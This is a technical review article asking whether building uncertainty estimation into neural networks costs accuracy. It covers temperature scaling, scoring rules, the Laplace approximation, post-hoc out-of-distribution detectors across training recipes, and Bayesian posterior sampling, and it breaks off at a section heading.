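# Does building uncertainty estimation into a neural network cost predictive performance?

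## The argument against building uncertainty into a network, and how to test it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an optimiser repeatedly changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. A network that sorts images into classes outputs one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the largest probability is the prediction. That probability is often an unreliable measure of confidence, though people tend to read it as one. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates had worsened even as classification error fell.

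Uncertainty quantification is a field that aims to improve estimates of how uncertain a model's predictions are. Its practical product is a detector, an uncertainty score that flags inputs or predictions likely to go wrong, usually by means of a threshold. The crudest detector is one minus the largest predicted probability, which requires almost no extra computation.

A detector may have to catch two quite different sorts of trouble. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 defeats any reader, and a thousand more smudged digits would not help. Uncertainty from noise of this sort is aleatoric. A photograph of a shoe, shown to a digit classifier, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one of a kind that the training data did not contain. Here the uncertainty is epistemic: it comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*,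 shows nearly this case, with a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Some of the clothing received very low uncertainty scores. The line between the two sorts is less firm than the names suggest. As Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out, the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. (A digit that is ambiguous as an image may be perfectly plain from a recording of the pen strokes.)

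### Three kinds of method

A post-hoc method works on a finished network and does not retrain it. Temperature scaling is the standard example. It divides every logit zₖ by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An input with logits 3, 1 and 0 has class probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, the ordinary softmax, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. The first class is the most probable both times because dividing the logits by a positive number cannot change their order. The network's accuracy therefore stays the same.

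The user chooses T by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled examples held back from training. The NLL is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Whether 0.63 or 0.84 is better depends on how often the network is right about inputs like this one. If all its mistakes go to the second class, T = 1 gives a lower NLL when the network is right more than about 71% of the time, and T = 2 gives a lower NLL when it is right less often.

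Some other post-hoc methods can lower accuracy. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset, which can change the predicted class. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only such linear adjustment that never changes a prediction.

A training-modified method changes a network's architecture, loss, optimiser or training data to obtain uncertainty estimates. For example, an ordinary network that predicts house prices outputs one number per house. One such method adds a second output for the variance and replaces the squared-error loss with one that scores both outputs, so that the network also estimates how far off each price may be. This change requires some training.

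A sampling-based method needs several forward passes, or several networks, for each prediction. The simplest such method, the ensemble, trains five networks from different random starting weights, averages their probabilities, and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

Plenty of methods fall under two of these headings. An ordinary network is a point-estimate network, with one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead, called the prior before the training data are taken into account and the posterior afterwards. Its prediction is an average over the posterior,

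p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

where w stands for the weights and D for the training data. Nobody can compute this integral for a network of useful size, so practitioners usually draw a few dozen sets of weights from an approximate posterior, run the input through each and average. That makes the method training-modified as a rule, and sampling-based as well. Monte Carlo dropout is a milder case. Dropout switches off random units during training to curb overfitting, and many networks use it anyway. Leaving it on at prediction time and running the input through repeatedly gives a spread of answers, with no change to the training at all.

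### Two claims inside one argument

People usually state the case against building uncertainty in as a single complaint. It contains two claims, though, and they need different evidence.

One argument, the retrofit claim, is that built-in methods require a particular architecture, loss, optimiser or number of passes, so they can't be used on a network that already exists. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022) used this claim to motivate their own method, which trains a small second model on the internal features of a finished network. They wrote that most leading approaches need either a specific model structure or training from scratch. They also gave reasons why a developer might have to work with a finished network: companies rank uncertainty below accuracy in products such as recommendation systems, some models already carry fairness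 or privacy constraints, and in transfer learning a pretrained model is already available.

Papers now commonly open with this claim. *TrustMix* (2026) applies it to Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and kernel-based methods, which "typically require modifying or retraining the base model". Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, apply it to evidential learning, where a network must output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities from the start of training, which pretrained networks rarely do. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, turn it into a rule for practitioners that only post-hoc approaches apply once a model has been trained.

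The claim that uncertainty estimation cannot be retrofitted to a finished network is mostly right as a practical matter and hardly needs an experiment, but it has exceptions. A finished network with dropout layers can already run Monte Carlo dropout, and any finished network can serve as the first member of an ensemble if its owner still has the data and the budget to train four more. More importantly, the claim implies nothing about accuracy, and it does not apply to a developer who has not yet trained the network.

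The accuracy claim is that the changed network predicts worse. In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) write that developers often leave uncertainty out of off-the-shelf networks "due to adverse effects on predictive performance". Their introduction cites only one earlier paper for this, by Seitzer and colleagues, which is limited evidence for a claim about neural networks in general because it concerns the two-output kind described above. Canal and colleagues write less specifically that methods intrinsic to the model "will likely impact" performance on the task, but they give no measurement or size for the effect.

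*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful statement of the accuracy claim, although it rejects the claim. It describes a belief in "an inherent trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty" in Bayesian learning. Shen and colleagues trace this belief to the failure of variational methods, which train an approximate posterior directly, to keep up as networks grew, and to doubts raised in several theoretical papers that these methods could ever work. They present an optimiser called IVON, which they tested on large networks, as evidence that the belief is false.

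Some papers make a weaker claim, that uncertainty methods can change a network's predictions, which readers can easily mistake for a claim that they reduce accuracy. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, sort methods by whether they preserve the original network's predictions. Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout fail this test, as does the Laplace approximation, a post-hoc method that fits a bell curve around the finished weights. They mark temperature scaling as failing too, because it changes the probabilities, although it never changes the winning class. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) likewise objects to sampling because the average over sampled weights does not in general equal the original output. Both papers are correct, but a different prediction may just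 as well be a better one. Someone who has already validated a network for a medical device has good reason to want identical outputs, but that is not evidence that changing them reduces accuracy.

### What to measure

Testing the accuracy claim requires at least two numbers per network, one for the predictions and one for the uncertainty estimates. Several popular measures combine the two. In the table below, N is the number of test inputs, pᵢ(k) is the probability that the network gives class k on input i, yᵢ is the correct class, and ŷᵢ is the predicted class. The detector's score is u, and a higher score means less certainty. For the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, where bin m holds nₘ predictions with average confidence confₘ and accuracy accₘ.

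| Measure | Formula | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) | predictions only |
| NLL | −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) | both |
| Brier score | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢ(k) − 1(yᵢ = k))² | both |
| ECE | Σₘ (nₘ/N) · abs(accₘ − confₘ) | calibration |
| AUROC | P(u of a bad case > u of a good case) + ½ P(tie) | ranking |
| Accuracy at coverage c | correct answers among the cN inputs with lowest u, divided by cN | both |

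The symbol 1(…) equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Lower is better for NLL, Brier score and ECE. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so values from different papers may not be comparable. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes AUROC as the probability that a positive case scores above a negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC can measure the detection of wrong predictions or of OOD inputs, which are different tests. Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers when it may decline the most uncertain ones.

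These measures can rank the same classifiers differently. Two hypothetical classifiers each receive 1,000 inputs. Classifier A is right on 950 of them and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to all of them. Classifier B is right on 940, and its 60 mistakes have its 60 lowest confidences. A is more accurate, and its ECE is zero because its constant confidence equals its success rate, a degenerate case that Valdenegro-Toro warns about. But A's AUROC for detecting its own errors is 0.5, while B's is 1.

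If each system declines the 100 inputs it is least sure of, coverage falls to 90%. A's scores give no grounds for choosing, so it declines 100 at random and stays at about 95% accuracy, with some 45 errors among 900 answers. B declines all 60 of its mistakes along with 40 correct answers, so its remaining answers are all right. It would be more accurate than A after declining only 11 inputs. Real detectors never rank this well, but at 90% coverage B matches A's accuracy if just 15 of its 60 mistakes are among the 100 declined inputs, where chance alone would put 6. Whether one point of accuracy is a real loss therefore depends on whether anybody will use the option to decline, since A is the better classifier if the system must answer everything.

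Researchers disagree about whether a measure of failure detection should also depend on the classifier's accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) treats this dependence as a fault. A curve of error against coverage starts from the network's overall error, so an ensemble can look like a better detector merely because it classifies better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) instead recommends the area under that curve as the main measure, because it captures undetected errors whichever part of the system is responsible. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) agrees that AUROC alone ignores the classifier's accuracy, but finds that the area under the curve puts too much weight on confident mistakes and proposes a corrected version.

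Whether to use a measure that combines accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on the question. A combined measure suits a buyer choosing a whole system, but it can mislead a test of whether building in uncertainty lowers accuracy. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) can improve while accuracy drops, and AUROC for detecting errors can be better for a network that makes more mistakes if those mistakes are easy to spot. The test therefore has to report accuracy at full coverage, where the network answers every input, as a separate result.

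### Why no conflict is necessary in principle

The best theoretical reason to doubt an inherent trade-off is an old result about scoring forecasts. Suppose the true class probabilities for some input are q and a forecaster announces p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no announcement has a better expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. NLL is strictly proper. Its expected value splits into two parts:

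−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

The forecaster cannot change the first part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The Brier score behaves the same way, since its expected value is Σₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + 1 − Σₖqₖ².

A classifier that picks class k is right with probability qₖ, so the most accurate pick is the class with the largest qₖ. A network that outputs the true probabilities q exactly therefore achieves the best possible accuracy as well as the best possible NLL and Brier score. If q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the network picks the first class and is right 60% of the time, which is the most any classifier can achieve.

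Perfect probabilities guarantee the best accuracy, but a network can reach that accuracy with poor probabilities. A network that outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the same input is also right 60% of the time, but its expected NLL is 1.85, compared with 0.90 for the true probabilities. Both predictions have the same expected accuracy because accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one.

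Ordinary classifiers already train on NLL, usually called cross-entropy, and it is not settled why they are still badly calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro mention overfitting as the classical suspected cause, then cite results on very large models that complicate that explanation. The theorem concerns only expected scores under the true distribution, and it assumes the forecaster can choose any p. A real network has finite data and a finite architecture, and the training data do not determine a target q for a digit classifier shown a shoe.

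### Four ways a conflict can enter

Each gap between the theorem and practice could allow a trade-off between uncertainty estimation and predictive performance. Three of the four gaps below come from design choices that could be improved, but the fourth, limited compute, will always remain to some degree.

A Bayesian network needs a prior over its weights and a likelihood, the assumed link between weights and data, and either can be wrong. If the prior favours weights that are too small, the posterior average leans towards functions that are too flat, which worsens both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that averaging models by their probability is optimal only if the true model is among those compared, which is a strong assumption for neural networks. In their meta-model paper, Shen and colleagues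 add that a misspecified Bayesian model can be severely miscalibrated, so the user may lose accuracy and still get bad uncertainty estimates. The 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues also lists the lack of a good prior as a possible cause of problems, along with difficulties with a scaling factor that sets how much the data count relative to the prior.

Training on NLL can also reduce accuracy when the network can't express the true probabilities, because the approximation with the best NLL may not be the most accurate one. For example, a classifier with a single weight w might give class 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wx)). Forty inputs in every forty-one are at x = 1, where class 1 is correct 60% of the time. The remaining one is at x = 10, where class 1 is correct 1% of the time. Any positive w gives an accuracy of 59%. But it also makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class at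 x = 10, and the loss there outweighs the gain at x = 1. The best NLL therefore needs a negative w, which lowers accuracy to 41%. Large networks are rarely this restricted, but uncertainty methods often add restrictions of their own. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the usual variational approximations understate epistemic uncertainty because they cover a single region of good weights when the true posterior has many. Some methods constrain the layers themselves, which risks reducing accuracy directly.

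Then there is the loss. The two-output network for house prices normally trains on the Gaussian NLL, which for a predicted mean μ, a predicted variance σ² and a true value y is, up to a constant,

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The gradient of the Gaussian NLL with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so an example with a predicted variance of 4 contributes a quarter of the gradient it would at a variance of 1. If the network predicts high variance early in training for examples that are hard but not noisy, it stops learning them. Bramlage and Curio describe the general problem that, while either output is far from its best value, training fits the other under false assumptions. They instead train the mean alone on squared error, freeze it, and then fit the variance. On a benchmark for estimating depth in photographs, they report a lower prediction error with this method than with an ensemble trained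 on the Gaussian NLL.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) compared calibration methods on three image classification datasets with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Several methods improved calibration but lowered accuracy, including focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. The paper's own method had the lowest ECE on all three datasets and competitive accuracy. At least in this comparison, the trade-off came from particular losses rather than from calibration during training in general.

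Compute is the last of the four. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, an ensemble of M networks takes M times as much compute to train and run as one network, and M = 5 is the common choice. Monte Carlo dropout takes the usual amount of compute to train but needs S passes per prediction. Variational training roughly doubles both the number of parameters and the training compute, and it also needs S passes per prediction. Its random draws of weights add noise to each training step, so a run stopped at the usual number of steps may end further from its optimum. A team with a fixed compute budget has to use a smaller network or a shorter run to make up for this, and may lose accuracy even if the method itself does no harm.

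Unequal compute can also make a method look better than it is. Five networks together often beat one, but that comparison doesn't show how well a single network could have done with five times the compute. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at matched compute where possible, since much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with an M-fold increase in training compute, where M is the number of networks.

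## Detectors added to a finished network

The case against building in uncertainty estimation assumes that training the network for accuracy alone and then adding a detector is a good alternative. How good it is depends on the detector and, less obviously, on the network's training.

### Scores that leave every prediction alone

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the largest predicted probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it on images, text and speech. Its AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones was 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

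MSP ranks inputs well even where the probabilities are poor. The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average probability of 86%, and its answers on images of random noise averaged 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher, so MSP separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The ranking gets worse when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, MSP separated weblog words from newspaper words with an AUROC of only 0.61.

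MSP uses only the network's final output. The layer before the logits, the penultimate layer, turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and an input can have a confident prediction even though its features lie far from those of any training example. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring that distance directly. Their Mahalanobis score takes four steps:

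1. Run the training set through the finished network and record the features f(x) of each example.
2. Average the features of each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each example the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from what remains. It records how widely features normally spread in each direction.
4. For a new input, compute the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that spread:

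u(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. An input two units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. An input two units away along the second feature scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

Lee and colleagues justify the score with a known result. If the features of each class are normally distributed and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, so a softmax classifier's features need not be normally distributed, and in practice they often aren't. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the score's performance varied widely across models, and connected this to large differences in the lengths of the feature vectors, which violate the normality assumption. Rescaling every feature vector to length one improved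 detection across 44 models without retraining.

In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs, AUROC was 0.899 for MSP and 0.939 for the Mahalanobis score. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis result to 0.991. One shifts the input slightly towards the nearest class before measuring, and the other combines scores from several layers, using weights fitted on validation samples. More than half of the improvement over MSP therefore came from the additions.

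Neither MSP nor the Mahalanobis score alters the network's output. Whatever they are worth as detectors, they cannot reduce its accuracy.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the finished network's weights, can change predictions. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and comes with software for it.

Ordinary training often minimises the sum of two terms, the NLL summed over the training examples and a penalty on large weights, ‖w‖²/(2γ²). Minimising this total loss L(w) is the same as finding the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior with variance γ². At the trained weights w\* the slope of L is zero, so nearby the loss looks like a bowl:

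L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), and the exponential of minus a bowl is a Gaussian. So

p(w | D) ≈ N(w\*, H⁻¹), with H = γ⁻² I − Σₙ ∇² log p(yₙ | xₙ, w\*)

The variance is small where the loss rises steeply, because only a narrow range of weights fits the data well, and large where the loss is flat, because many settings of the weights fit about equally well.

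H is hard to work with because it is so large. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its full Hessian would have more than 600 trillion entries. The last-layer version keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits the Gaussian only to the final layer's weights. With a thousand classes, that layer still has about two million weights, so its Hessian would have about four trillion entries. The usual shortcut is to approximate this Hessian with a factorisation called KFAC, which stores two smaller matrices with about five million entries in total.

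With the features fixed, each logit zₖ has a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the original logit. Its variance vₖ depends on the input and is large when the features point in directions that the training data covered thinly. The network could average over sampled weights, but Gillis and Trappenberg describe a closed-form calculation as the default. A common one, the probit approximation, is

pₖ ∝ exp(zₖ / √(1 + πvₖ/8))

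In a two-class network with a single logit of 2, the predicted probability is 0.88 when the variance is zero and 0.71 when it is 10. This resembles temperature scaling, except that the divisor depends on the input and also on the class, which means it can change which class is predicted. For example, logits of 3 and 2.5 with variances of 4 and 1 become 1.87 and 2.12. In regression, the linearised calculation keeps the network's output as the mean and only adds variance around it. Whether the Laplace approximation preserves predictions therefore depends on the task and on how the user computes the average.

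Daxberger and colleagues wrote that the method adds uncertainty "without loss of predictive performance". Their results support this for the last-layer version, which kept the original network's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared, with almost no extra computation. Applying the method to all the weights of a finished network usually gave worse results because the averaged predictions fitted the data less well.

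The gain in OOD detection was tiny. With the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on OOD inputs fell from 76% to 69%, which helps anyone who uses the probabilities directly. But AUROC rose only from 0.921 to 0.922, and on MNIST it fell slightly, from 0.965 to 0.962. A variant that Daxberger and colleagues had selected for its robustness to shifted data lowered confidence on the CIFAR-10 network's OOD inputs to 56%, with an AUROC of 0.924. The method lowered confidence on unfamiliar inputs but did little to improve their ranking against familiar ones, and a detector with a freely chosen threshold uses only that ranking. The method's main attraction is still convenience, and *laplax* (2025), a newer software package, offers it as an efficient way to make a standard network Bayesian.

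### One architecture and 56 training recipes

Researchers usually test a new detector on a network trained in one standard way. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, asked what happens when the training changes. They kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training data (ImageNet, photographs in a thousand classes) fixed, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks that differed in their training recipes. One was the original 2015-style baseline. Fifteen came from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, 22 from various forms of data augmentation, seven from contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, and ten from modern recipes tuned for accuracy. The last had frozen random filters. None of the recipes aimed at OOD detection. (The conference's abstract of *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives 54 models, but the paper's full table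 lists 56. Two of those have identical accuracy and ECE to two decimals, so they may be the same network.)

The eight OOD test sets ranged from classes that closely resemble ImageNet's to textures, handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure. Hyperparameters chosen for one recipe can give it an advantage over others, so Krumpl and colleagues retuned them for each network.

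Over all networks, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of only 0.04, although many researchers had expected more accurate classifiers to be better at OOD detection. The correlation was 0.38 among networks less accurate than the baseline's 76.19%, and −0.08 from the baseline upwards. Krumpl and colleagues call this a rise followed by a fall. The rise comes mostly from adversarial training, which at its most extreme cut accuracy to 54.55% and the average AUROC over all detectors and test sets to 0.706. A developer who simply wants a better classifier would be unlikely to train a network that way.

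A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, but the fall is clearer in the results for individual networks. Of the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline, 24 had a lower average AUROC. The other two, trained with the augmentation schemes AutoAugment and AugMix, exceeded the baseline's average by less than 0.01. The most accurate network, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, had an average AUROC of 0.743, against 0.891 for the baseline.

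The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives more detail on four recipes. MixUp trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with other changes. The last two columns below give the share of OOD images, here photographs of plants and animals, that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. A detector that guessed at random would also accept 95% of the OOD images.

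| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC, 21 detectors | Missed by largest logit | Missed by ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19% | 0.891 | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

ReAct is a detector that clips unusually large features before it computes its score. It works on the baseline because familiar and unfamiliar images produce different activation patterns in that network. The modern recipes change those patterns. Under TorchVision 2, the features had less than a quarter of the baseline's total variance and about a third of its average length, and far more of them were close to zero. ReAct missed one OOD image in six on the baseline and nearly nine in ten under TorchVision 2.

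Other detectors lost much less AUROC relative to the baseline. GRAM, which uses correlations between features at many layers, lost an average of 0.017, and fDBD, which measures distances to the boundaries between classes, lost 0.022. SCALE, which reshapes the features before scoring, had the best average rank of all 21 detectors, but its results varied widely with the recipe. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 21% of the variation in AUROC to the particular pairing of network and detector, 10% to the network alone and 7% to the detector alone. They recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for heavily regularised networks. For other networks, they recommend testing the candidate detectors on the network itself.

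A detector that is stable on OOD inputs may be useless for catching ordinary mistakes. GRAM had an AUROC of 0.50 at separating right from wrong predictions on ImageNet, which is no better than guessing. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, scored 0.63, and MSP scored 0.85. But GRAM was better than MSP at telling misclassified ImageNet images from OOD ones, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.68. A system that has to catch both misclassifications and OOD inputs probably needs two scores.

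### What the comparison shows about causes

Adding a detector without changing the training does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates, because developers usually choose a training recipe for accuracy, and that choice can weaken the detector. Post-hoc detection can therefore lower predictive performance if a developer keeps a less accurate recipe for the detector's sake. For example, a developer who depends on ReAct might reasonably stay with the baseline recipe, which is 4.7 points less accurate than TorchVision 2.

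The choice of training recipe can avoid some of that loss in detection performance. A network trained with timm A2, a modern recipe, reached 79.86% accuracy, and the detectors' average AUROC on it was 0.867, close to the baseline's 0.891. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the detectors missed 55% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 42% for the baseline. The other way to reduce the loss is to switch to a more stable detector.

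Greater accuracy probably does not itself weaken the detectors. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC within the augmentation, pretraining or modern-recipe groups. Two closely related recipes, timm A1 and A1h, had accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15% but average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.757.

All the networks had the same architecture and training images, so neither can explain the differences between them. This makes the study more informative than earlier ones that varied both. But because the study compared existing recipes, it cannot show which part of a recipe is responsible. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the weights over training, and any of these, or some combination, might be responsible. Each recipe also supplied only one network, so the comparison does not show how much results vary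 between training runs of the same recipe. The study does establish that good detection on the baseline is weak evidence of good detection elsewhere. A smaller check with four vision transformers, a different type of image network, also found higher accuracy without better OOD detection.

Experiments that change one ingredient at a time are better evidence about causes. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), adding MixUp to training lowered the AUROC of MSP by 0.04, of the energy score (which pools all the logits into one number) by 0.15, and of ODIN (which combines MSP with a temperature and a small change to the input) by 0.21. It raised the AUROC of KNN by 0.03. The comparison was meant to show that a new method benefits most from MixUp, which is a reason for some caution. Still, Krumpl and colleagues found the same split between scores based on logits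 and scores based on distances.

Label smoothing tends to raise accuracy, but it can make a network's mistakes harder to detect. It takes a share of each training label from the correct class and spreads it equally across all classes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that it consistently made networks worse at rejecting their own errors across a range of large tasks and architectures. They attribute this to label smoothing lowering the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right.

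If the predicted class is right with probability q, label smoothing with strength α over K classes lowers its average training target from q to (1 − α)q + α/K. The drop, α(q − 1/K), grows with q. With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, a target of 0.95 drops by about 0.095 and a target of 0.40 by about 0.04. This alone would narrow the gap between them without reversing their order. But a trained network's logits also vary for other reasons, and when the gap is narrower, that variation is more likely to rank a wrong prediction above a right one.

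A later correction can reduce some of the calibration error. The TorchVision 2 network had an ECE of 41%. Its accuracy was 81%, so overconfidence could account for at most 19 of those points, and most of the error was underconfidence. Temperature scaling should remove much of this error. But dividing every logit by the same number does not change how inputs rank by their largest logit, so the detector in the table would still miss 77.52% of the OOD images.

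### Held-out data and lost information

Most post-hoc methods still need data. The Mahalanobis score needs labelled training examples to compute its means and covariance, and someone who downloaded the network may not have them. The Laplace approximation needs the training set for H and a value for the prior variance γ². Daxberger and colleagues describe a way to choose γ² from the training data alone. Using validation data is more common, but they cite earlier work in which this left the network overconfident on outliers. The remedy there was to add a set of OOD examples to the tuning.

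Detectors are meant to catch unexpected inputs, so users may not have OOD examples to tune them on. Krumpl and colleagues define post-hoc detection as working without such examples, yet they tuned the adjustable detectors on a held-out set that included some. Their results may therefore be somewhat better than a user without OOD examples could expect. In their meta-model paper, Shen and colleagues instead added noise to validation images, treated the noisy copies as OOD, and stopped training the second model when it best separated the copies from the originals. This avoids collecting OOD data, but it assumes that real OOD inputs will look somewhat like noise.

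More data cannot restore information that the network has discarded. If an unfamiliar image and a familiar one end up with the same final features, which is called feature collapse, then MSP, the Mahalanobis score on those features and the last-layer Laplace approximation will treat them identically. Their features in earlier layers may still differ. Shen and colleagues trained their second model on a network for handwritten digits and tested it with pictures of clothing. It separated digits from clothing better with features from two layers than with features from either layer alone. Lee and colleagues also found that early layers often gave better scores than the final one. A detector that can use the whole network is therefore less vulnerable to feature collapse than one restricted to the output.

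A single network also contains little information about what another network trained from a different random start would have predicted. The Laplace approximation covers only the weights around one solution, whereas an ensemble includes several solutions. When Daxberger and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.940 for OOD inputs, compared with 0.922 for the default Laplace version. They argue that relying on a single solution may be less limiting than it sounds. The ensemble, the variational network and the network that sampled its weights during training all took two to five times as long to train and run as the ordinary network. Only the ensemble ranked OOD inputs better than the Laplace approximation did.

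## Sampling the Bayesian posterior of an image and a text classifier

The Laplace approximation describes the posterior only near one trained network, whereas Bayes' rule requires an average over all settings of the weights. If an accurate version of that average predicted worse than ordinary training, this would be strong evidence that uncertainty estimation reduces accuracy, because a crude approximation could not be the reason. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth et al., 2020) ran this test on an image classifier and a text classifier and found that the Bayesian average predicted clearly worse. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram et al., 2021) repeated the test on nearly the same networks with a far more exact method and found that the Bayesian average beat ordinary training. Most of the disagreement came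 from data augmentation.

### Averaging over sampled networks

Bayesian model averaging replaces the integral over the posterior with a sum over S sampled sets of weights:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

Averaging the predictions of several sampled networks can give a reasonable probability even when each network is overconfident. Suppose ten sampled networks classify a blurred photograph, and seven give "cat" a probability of 0.99 while three give it 0.01. The average is about 0.70. Izmailov and colleagues saw this pattern in their own samples, where the probability of the correct class for some test images swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to the next.

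Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to draw such samples. It starts from some setting of the weights and takes random steps, under rules that ensure that in the long run it visits each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The user discards the early steps, called burn-in, and keeps a selection of the later ones as samples.

Wenzel and colleagues used a version that looks much like ordinary training. Let L(w) be the total loss from the Laplace approximation, that is, the summed NLL plus the penalty that the prior puts on the weights. The sampler gives the weights w a momentum m and repeats two updates:

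m ← (1 − hγ) m − h ∇L(w) + √(2hγT) R

w ← w + h m

Here h is the step size, γ is a friction term, R is fresh Gaussian noise and T is a temperature, which equals 1 for the true posterior. At T = 0 the noise disappears, leaving stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a common optimiser. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) build a software library around this connection, so that changing one setting turns a training run into a sampling run.

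To save compute, this sampler estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The batches add extra noise and the finite steps add some error, so the samples come from a slightly distorted posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues removed both problems with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC draws a random momentum m and moves the weights w across the loss surface L(w) like a frictionless particle. It simulates this motion in many tiny steps, each of which needs the gradient over the whole training set. It then compares the total energy H = L(w) + ½‖m‖² at the start and end, and accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). A perfect simulation would conserve H and accept every move, so this test corrects for the error from taking finite steps.

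### What sampling demands of ordinary training

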